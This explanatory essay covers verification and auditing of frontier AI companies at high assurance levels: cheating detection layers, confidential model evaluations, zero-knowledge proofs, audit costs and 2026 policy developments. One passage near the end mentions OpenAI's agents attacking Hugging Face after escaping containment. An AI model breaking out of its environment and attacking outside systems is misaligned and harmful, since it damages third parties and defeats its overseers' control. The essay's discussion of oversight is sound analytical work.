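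Auditing a company is in one respect easier than inspecting a country. The IAEA needs a state's consent, and when a state refuses, the agency can do little except report the refusal to the UN Security Council. A government can order a company on its own territory to admit auditors, and fine it or shut it down if it refuses. This advantage disappears if the government is helping the company cheat.

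### Six layers of checking

The most detailed attempt to bring these lessons to AI is the design by Baker and colleagues, which started from a framework the IAEA uses. They wanted rival states to be able to check each other's large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A checker has to establish four things:

- the declared work is what the developer actually did
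- the declared work followed the rules
- the known datacentres didn't do any other large-scale work
- the developer has no hidden datacentres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A cheater will choose the method least likely to be caught, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration, a 90 per cent chance of catching hidden work in a known datacentre, and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden datacentre. A cheater would then build a hidden datacentre and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught, even if inspectors raised their chance of catching hidden work in known datacentres to 99 per cent.

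Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, three technical and three based on people. The technical layers use security features inside the AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with re-runs of declared work. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, would cover all four tasks. For instance, a chip's records, a power reading or an engineer might each reveal undeclared work in a known datacentre.

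The layers also make each other harder to defeat. To fool a chip's security features, a cheat may need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to alter the hardware, or a manufacturer to change the design. One person with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a design change needs several approvals, so many people in the company would normally know about it. Each of them is a possible whistleblower. Someone who hides a datacentre under water to escape satellites may likewise have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build one.

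Some failures would weaken several layers at once, however.

| What goes wrong | Layers it weakens | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Developers learn to train across huge numbers of consumer devices | All three technical layers, which watch AI chips | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, since many people would have to take part |
| AI agents replace most engineers | Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources | The technical layers; intercepted communications |
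| A dangerous run needs few chips and few people | Sensors, whose errors could hide it, and the layers based on people | Chip features and devices that intercept data |
| A government helps the company cheat | Whistleblowers and interviews; any chips from suppliers the government controls | Other states' intelligence; sensors built elsewhere |
| Chips disappeared before tracking began | The technical layers, since inspectors can't monitor chips they haven't found | Whistleblowers and intelligence |

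The row about small runs is the most serious for an AAL-4 audit, because AAL-4 requires more than this treaty design tries to deliver. Baker and colleagues deliberately left small-scale work out of their design, partly because checking it would intrude on a much larger amount of ordinary computing. They think chip features and intercepted data might cover some of it, but they expect the security of current chips to be inadequate, and the best versions of the interception devices would require new hardware. To find the hidden thirteenth run on 100 chips, known to a handful of people, an auditor would have to rely on these two layers, which are the least finished.

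The auditor also needs a plan for ambiguous signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks, and only after that temporarily pausing the company's computing or imposing a partial penalty. Each step exposes more of the company's work, so an honest company with messy records could have to reveal a great deal.

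Other researchers are still working out what such a system should look like. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one that rival states could fit to existing datacentres without exposing private information. Cankaya published it as a working draft so that experts in engineering, security and international policy could point out its mistakes.

### Why inspection can make both sides less safe

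States rarely agree to limit their weapons, although an arms race is expensive for everyone in it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help an enemy win a war. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the refusal, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

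Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that might inspect it. If the first is to keep its promise, it has to expect to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the condition is:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet, *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict, *G* is what the cheat gains by arming, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the cheat loses the deal's benefits if its weapons appear or if inspectors catch it earlier.

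Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 100, *k* is 1, and secret arming has a 5 per cent chance of success each month. The right side is then 4, so inspectors need at least a 37 per cent chance of detecting an attempt each month. If the chance of success doubles to 10 per cent, the right side rises to 9 and inspectors need an 89 per cent chance. A state that can arm quickly therefore has to accept much closer inspection.

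Inspections can also be too thorough. If they show the inspecting state where the other's defences are weak, it may prefer to attack rather than keep the deal. Suppose it would attack once inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating. A deal would then be possible if inspectors needed a 37 per cent chance, but not if they needed 89 per cent. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible.

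Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that a general limit on arms would have needed, because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses. The most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor for itself. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could never reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

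The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of global military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending this one problem caused. States also have other reasons to refuse a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before verification matters. The foreword to physicist Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. An AI company could likewise cite secrecy when it doesn't want an audit.

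The Iraqi case complicates the rule that auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, since otherwise any cheat could just refuse. But Iraq refused partly for reasons unrelated to hidden weapons. An auditor who can't see something should withhold the assurance without concluding that the company is cheating.

### Model weights and training methods

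Coe and Vaynman argue that transparency and security conflict most when what inspectors have to check is close to other secrets. In an AI company, what inspectors have to check is often itself the secret. The best evidence of how a company trained a model is its code, data and weights, and anyone who copied them could build or run the model.

Weights and methods need different protection. The weights of a large model may fill a terabyte, and nobody can memorise them, so the company mainly has to stop auditors from copying files. But an idea for making training more efficient might fit into a paragraph, and an auditor who has understood it can repeat it at a later job without copying anything. Companies may therefore be more willing to let auditors run a model than to let them read how the company made it. Anthropic's terms with METR, for example, exclude the design of Anthropic's models.

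An auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. Some countries' export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which would be a particular problem for an audit team drawn from rival states.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspector is a military rival. A company can safely show a domestic auditor more than one state could show another, because the auditor isn't a rival. But AAL-4 is meant to convince readers as sceptical as a rival state, and a rival will want its own people, or people it trusts, to do the checking. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification partly because inspectors with more physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this is the kind of access states are most likely to refuse.

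### Auditors who see only part

The simplest way to protect secrets is to limit who sees what. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" may read a competitor's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. They also suggest dividing an audit so that different people examine different parts. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on devices it issues and monitors, and face penalties if they leak anything.

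This division can help a dishonest company. Auditors often discover omissions by noticing that two pieces of evidence don't fit together, and if one person sees the chip records and another sees the list of models, neither may notice. The lead auditor can reduce the problem by asking each specialist for results in a common unit. Suppose a specialist who knows a model's design reports that training it should have taken 3,000 chip-months, and another who checked the datacentre reports that the chips were busy for 3,400. The lead auditor can see that 400 chip-months are unexplained, but learns nothing about the design.

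Monitored devices have the same drawback as employees who watch the auditors, because both show the company which files the auditors opened. To avoid this, the company could have an independent security firm monitor the devices and report only attempts to copy protected material.

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do some of the checking, because their operators can wipe their memory afterwards. An agent could read the training code, answer an agreed question and then lose everything else it had learned. Both sides would have to trust the agent, and it's unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

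### Managed access

Arms inspectors use a procedure called managed access to enter places that hold unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member state demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and restrict chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. The Additional Protocol also allows managed access, for example to protect commercial secrets.

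In a datacentre, the company could cover screens and customers' names while inspectors counted the chips and read the power meters. The equivalent of a restricted chemical test would be a program that searched the machines' storage and reported only whether it contained any large model file missing from the company's list. The auditors would have to supply the program and make sure it could reach all the storage. Otherwise, the company could hide a file from the search.

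The convention lets the inspected state keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive. That may be acceptable for a chemical plant, which is hard to clean completely, but engineers could wipe a hidden project from a datacentre in much less time. No state demanded one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure is untested against a state determined to cheat.

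### One-way links

A data diode is a connection that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other has only a light sensor. Even someone who takes over the computers at both ends can't send anything back.

A company could use a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, to send its monitoring records to an auditor continuously. The auditor would receive the records without being able to send commands or malicious software into the datacentre. But the diode controls only the direction of the data, so the company would still have to make sure the records contained no secrets.

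The auditor can instead supply and protect a small group of computers, while the company controls everything that leaves the room. Baker and colleagues call this a trusted cluster. A diode could carry the company's weights, code and logs into the room, and a separate, very slow channel could carry the result out.

How well a limit on outgoing information protects the company depends on the secret. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits. If only 1,000 bits may leave each day, a dishonest auditor would need about 22 million years to get the model out. A 100-word description of a training method takes about 4,800 bits, which could leave in five days. The company can reduce this risk by agreeing on the possible answers in advance, so that only "pass" or "fail" leaves the room for each test. The auditor then has little evidence to show if the company disputes a failure, and can't easily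 follow up on something unexpected.

### Testing a model that neither side can copy

An auditor who wants to test a model has a secret too, because a company that sees the questions can train its models to pass. A confidential evaluation is meant to protect both sides, and uses the trusted execution environments described earlier, also known as secure enclaves:

1. The company encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test questions.
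2. Both sides read the program that will run the test and agree on what it may report.
3. The chip sends each side a signed report that it is running that program and nothing else.
4. Each side sends its decryption key directly to the isolated part of the chip.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using its PySyft software on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests so far have covered only small systems that aren't in production. The pilot shows that the steps can work together, but provides little evidence that they would work for a frontier model that runs across many chips, or against a company that attacks the hardware.

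Speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured how much the H100's confidential mode slowed language models with up to 70 billion weights. The slowdown was below 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest models.

Security is the harder problem, because current chips are vulnerable to anyone with physical access. The company's engineers can try to extract the test questions if the computer is in their building, and the auditor can try to extract the weights if it is in the auditor's. A neutral datacentre might satisfy both sides, as long as neither could get physical access to the computer.

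The auditor also has to know that the company supplied the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights and code in the enclave match those the company uses in deployment, which requires enclaves on the deployed systems too. The company may worry that secret test questions could extract valuable information from its model. It can limit this risk by letting the program report only a score, or by insisting on seeing some of the questions, though seeing them would make it easier for the company to cheat.

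### Proving a result without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip. A small example shows how a person can prove something about a secret without revealing it. Suppose a company has a secret number, 6. It has published the number 8, which is the remainder after dividing 5^6 by 23. To prove that it knows the secret:

1. The company picks a random number, 10, and sends the auditor the remainder of 5^10, which is 9.
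2. The auditor replies with a random number, 4.
3. The company calculates 10 + 4 × 6 = 34. The remainders of powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so it subtracts 22 and sends 12.
4. The auditor checks that 5^12 and 9 × 8^4 leave the same remainder. Both leave 18.

The company's random number hides the secret, and someone who doesn't know the secret can pass only by guessing the auditor's number in advance. With numbers this small, the auditor could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

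Proofs about AI models are much more complicated but follow a similar pattern. The company publishes a commitment to its weights instead of the number 8, and proves that those weights produced a particular answer.

Generating the proofs is still slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At close to 15 minutes each, 1,000 test questions would take one machine about ten days. Liang and colleagues reported a faster time for a model of the same size, but it covers only part of the calculation. Frontier companies don't usually publish the size of their models, but those models are probably many times larger.

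A zero-knowledge proof of this kind reveals the questions to the company, which has to run the model on them itself, whereas a secure enclave can hide them. The auditor can therefore use each set of questions only once, even if the company commits to its weights before seeing them. For tests of knowledge about biological weapons, the auditor may not want the company's staff to see the questions at all, and would then have to rely on an enclave or a trusted cluster.

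## Why the proposers call these levels infeasible today

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and they didn't recommend requiring either. They hope that techniques such as secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will eventually make both practical. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier company and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. "Most advanced" might mean companies that had produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

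Brundage and colleagues also estimated when each level would be ready. Auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits, and they might manage AAL-2 by early to mid-2026. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both "if significant investments begin soon". Brundage and colleagues marked the 2027 dates as uncertain.

### Three obstacles

According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors can't yet be sure they have seen everything, can't keep their findings up to date, and often need information that the company has good reason to keep secret.

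Brundage and colleagues would look for omissions by combining the whistleblower bounties, compute accounting and proof of training described earlier, and by having auditors compare a company's public documents with its private ones. They expect these methods to limit how large a hidden project could be, but not to explain everything a company does.

Even complete information soon goes out of date. If an auditor spends one day in every 90 checking what all the company's chips are doing, a hidden one-day run that starts at a random time has only about a 2 per cent chance of overlapping with the check. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that embedded auditors or automatic devices watch continuously.

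To protect secrets, the proposers suggest vetting auditors as governments vet people who handle classified material. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents without the sensitive details. Such summaries might work with an honest company, but with a dishonest one the auditor would need to control the AI system. A summary could also leave out a strange date or name that would have made a human reader suspicious.

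Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A live feed of chip use would help an auditor notice hidden training, but anyone who stole the feed could estimate the size of the company's next model. A single "normal" or "not normal" signal each day would reveal much less, but the auditor couldn't tell a faulty sensor from a forbidden run without asking for more data.

Brundage and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs could help with monitoring and secrecy. If a company replaced a system it had committed to, its proofs would no longer match the commitment. The company could also publish the proofs, so readers wouldn't have to trust an auditor. But producing them is still far too slow for frontier models.

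### What the audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and an AAL-2 audit one million dollars or more. They put AAL-3 and AAL-4 together at several million dollars a year. They stress that all these figures are very uncertain. Automation might lower the costs, but auditors might then spend more on computing power to reduce the risk of missing something.

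An AAL-3 audit could plausibly cost several million dollars. AVERI's own budget gives a rough idea of staff costs. According to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a Fortune report, AVERI sought $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of six, like the one METR has at Anthropic, would cost about $2.8 million a year. A full AAL-3 audit would probably need more people, since it also covers compute accounting, information security and governance.

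The same estimate looks too low for AAL-4. At AVERI's rate, three separate teams of ten people working all year would cost about 14 million dollars. Destroying the sample of 300 chips described earlier would add 9 million. Re-running work would add only about 100,000 dollars, if each of 300 checks uses 1,000 chips for ten minutes and a chip rents for 2 dollars an hour. The total of about 23 million leaves out monitoring devices, whistleblower rewards and the specialists who attack the verification system. Arthur Andersen charged Enron about 25 million dollars for an ordinary audit that didn't presume deception.

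A frontier company could afford 23 million dollars, since 100,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each cost 3 billion. Finding the auditors would be harder. If six companies each needed three teams of ten, they would need 180 auditors. The auditors would have to understand frontier AI and be independent of the companies they audit, and the teams at each company would have to work without shared tools or sources.

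### The research programme after eleven months

Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and frontier companies to fund research in six areas. Confidential evaluations, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, had advanced furthest by December 2026.

In August, Google DeepMind let outsiders run such a test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model released about a year earlier. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, describes two evaluations that used OpenMined's software. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions.

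According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), hardware attestation let the parties approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered Google's enclave. AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run.

This test went further than OpenMined's earlier pilot, which covered only systems that weren't in production. But Google was a willing partner and the chips ran in its own cloud, so the test provides little evidence that the method would work against a dishonest developer.

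Progress has been slower in the other five areas. The last column of the table gives the main result still missing from published work.

| Research area | Progress by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential evaluations at scale | Tests of a small commercial model in Google's cloud | Tests of the largest models, across many chips |
| Proof of training and proof of learning | Liu and Sharma's system slowed training by at most 19 per cent on two chips | A test on a frontier-size run, against a developer trying to break it |
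| Devices that detect changes | Cankaya and colleagues' partly simulated cable device; Kimpson's sensor on single chips; a FlexHEG prototype that measures power | Tests in a working frontier datacentre |
| Attacks on the verification tools | Researchers disguised training to fool their own detectors | Independent teams attacking a complete system |
| Model and system fingerprints | A signature based on how a model ranks possible next words | Error rates against a cheating company; ways to spot changed filters or instructions |
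| Formal verification | Proofs for small programs, mostly from before 2026 | A proven record-keeping tool for AI training |

Brundage and colleagues also want the leading companies to start pilots of AAL-3 audits, and later of AAL-4. They want the pilots to try methods that rely on people and test new technology in realistic settings, with published findings on what works and what doesn't.

No company appears to have announced a pilot labeled AAL-3. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI are testing some of the methods that rely on people, and the Google test tried new technology. But no project combines deep access for people with compute accounting, so nobody yet knows how well they work together.

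### Did the investments begin soon enough?

Brundage and colleagues didn't say how much investment would count as significant, and nobody seems to have published a total for spending on the programme. The results suggest the condition was partly met for AAL-3 and not met for AAL-4.

Outsiders gained far more access in the last three months of 2026 than they had before, but with early 2027 only weeks away, the companies still fell short of AAL-3 in several ways. Their auditors had no trustworthy accounting of compute, no oversight body received unredacted reports, and METR couldn't see the design of Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues had also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. METR avoids this problem by taking no fees from AI companies, but it relies on donors, and its approach doesn't show how to pay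 for audits of the whole industry.

The schedule had probably slipped at the lower levels too. No company appears to have announced a complete AAL-2 audit by mid-2026, and evaluators did not publish their minimum conditions for embedding until September.

The late-2027 date for AAL-4 was ambitious even with immediate investment. If a manufacturer had started work on chips with built-in FlexHEGs in January 2026, the chips would have reached general use at frontier companies in about September 2029, based on Petrie and Aarne's shortest estimate of 3.7 years.

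AAL-4 doesn't specifically require FlexHEGs, and auditors could attach devices to existing chips instead. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such a device would take less than two years. A well-funded team that began in January 2026 might finish one by the end of 2027, but it would not have time to install the devices across a company by then.

### What current rules ask for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board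 committee oversee it all.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common, government-appointed auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

Checking whether controls work is useful, but it wouldn't reveal the thirteenth run if the executives who ordered it never entered it in the company's approval system. The board committee adds some protection because the auditor can report to people other than the managers, but the committee will still learn only what the auditor saw.

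Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and an evaluator might have helped design the controls it is checking. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the gap she describes is real, and a dishonest company could choose the least demanding auditor without breaking the accord.

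California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. But it doesn't require an audit, so a false statement would probably come to light only if an employee reported it or something went wrong. The two newer California laws on evaluators, described earlier, could eventually help answer Desai's question about who is qualified.

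In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the weaknesses of SB 53 and of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Brundage also argues for examining whole organisations rather than individual models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to let independent evaluators test them, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model and test it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that give it false or misleading information. A company has more to fear from an official with these powers than from an evaluator it hired. Still, the Commission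 would need some reason to suspect a particular model, and the code doesn't ask evaluators to look for models the company has left out.

None of these rules requires an audit that assumes the company is lying. They mostly call for the kind of evidence used at AAL-1 and AAL-2, though California and Europe also penalize false statements. Penalties can discourage lying only if there is a fair chance of getting caught.

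### Talks between the United States and China

Brundage and colleagues' example of a use for AAL-4 is an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

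In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. That day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety,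 according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These agreements give an AAL-4 auditor almost nothing to verify. Sharing test methods doesn't limit what either country may build. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, so either could hide one by staying silent. The military promise does limit behaviour, but AAL-4 auditors would examine companies, not armies. Even inside an army, it would be hard to tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved a machine's choice.

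The chip dispute could also make inspections harder to accept. Shortly before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI technology to China. A Chinese company that had bought smuggled chips would expose this by letting inspectors count them. It would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had honoured every agreement about training, much as Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes. Brundage and colleagues also note that outside assessment of AI companies is less common in China, and don't try to solve the cultural and political problems of introducing it there.

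The research doesn't necessarily have to wait for an agreement. If a serious accident persuaded both governments to limit some kind of AI within weeks, they would have to rely on whatever checks already existed. Trustworthy checks might also lead each side to accept limits it would otherwise reject as unenforceable. But if Coe and Vaynman are right about the danger inspections pose to the inspected side, better technology for detecting cheating won't be enough unless it also protects secrets.

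### Whether to aim this high

Cheaper audits could deal with many problems sooner. For the 23 million dollars that an AAL-4 audit might cost, regulators could pay for about 23 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price. AAL-2 auditors can find negligence, selectively reported safety tests, and gaps between policy and practice. Recent incidents also seem to support this approach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI failed to contain them, and auditors wouldn't have needed to suspect the company of lying to find weaknesses in its test environment.

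Brundage and colleagues agree that the lower levels should come first, but they want research on the higher ones to start immediately because it will take years. Known incidents are a poor guide to how common deception is, since successful deception stays hidden. Work on the higher levels competes with work on the lower ones for some of the same people. An engineer designing tamper-proof enclosures probably wouldn't otherwise be reviewing safety tests, but a skilled evaluator on an AAL-3 pilot might be.

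Companies may object that auditors with full access are a security risk. Suppose 500 employees can reach a company's secrets and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 per cent. Adding 30 auditors who are equally likely to leak raises it to about 41 per cent. On these assumptions, auditors add little to a risk the company already accepts.

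The comparison is less reassuring if auditors take files away. If they use the company's machines instead, the company can watch what they open. AAL-4 therefore requires research on protecting secrets, since without it companies have a strong argument for refusing access.

A high grade could also give false comfort. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable finding on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. The risk is greater at AAL-4, because its readers are the people most likely to make dangerous decisions based on the result. Suppose one company in 20 is cheating, and readers believe the audit catches 90 per cent of cheats and never accuses an honest company. After a clean report, they will put the chance that the company is cheating at about 0.5 per cent. If the audit really catches only 30 per cent of cheats, the chance is about 3.6 per cent, or about seven times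 what they think.

Nobody has carried out an AAL-4 audit, so its real detection rate is unknown. Brundage and colleagues answer that each level comes with a list of what auditors assume and what they could miss. That helps careful readers, but most people will see only a summary. A company might describe an audit as AAL-3 when its auditors had broad access but no compute accounting. An accreditation body could forbid this. Pilots in which specialists deliberately hide training runs could let auditors measure detection rates instead of guessing them.

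AI improves faster than engineers can develop new hardware, and this problem is harder to address. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a run that needs 2,000 chips when engineers start work on a new device will need about 34 chips when the device arrives 3.7 years later. A FlexHEG on every chip could still record such a small run, and devices that fit existing datacentres would arrive sooner. Engineers could also make a device's rules updatable, although each update would give a dishonest company another chance to tamper with the device.

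The methods that rely on people could start now. Someone other than the company could pay the auditors, a public body could read their full reports, and auditors could choose whom to interview. Inspectors could make unannounced visits to count chips, and legislators could fund rewards for whistleblowers. None of this needs a new invention, so AAL-3 remains out of reach partly because companies and governments haven't agreed to these measures.

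Brundage and colleagues expect some of these methods not to scale, however, partly because auditors who handle the most sensitive information need intensive vetting.
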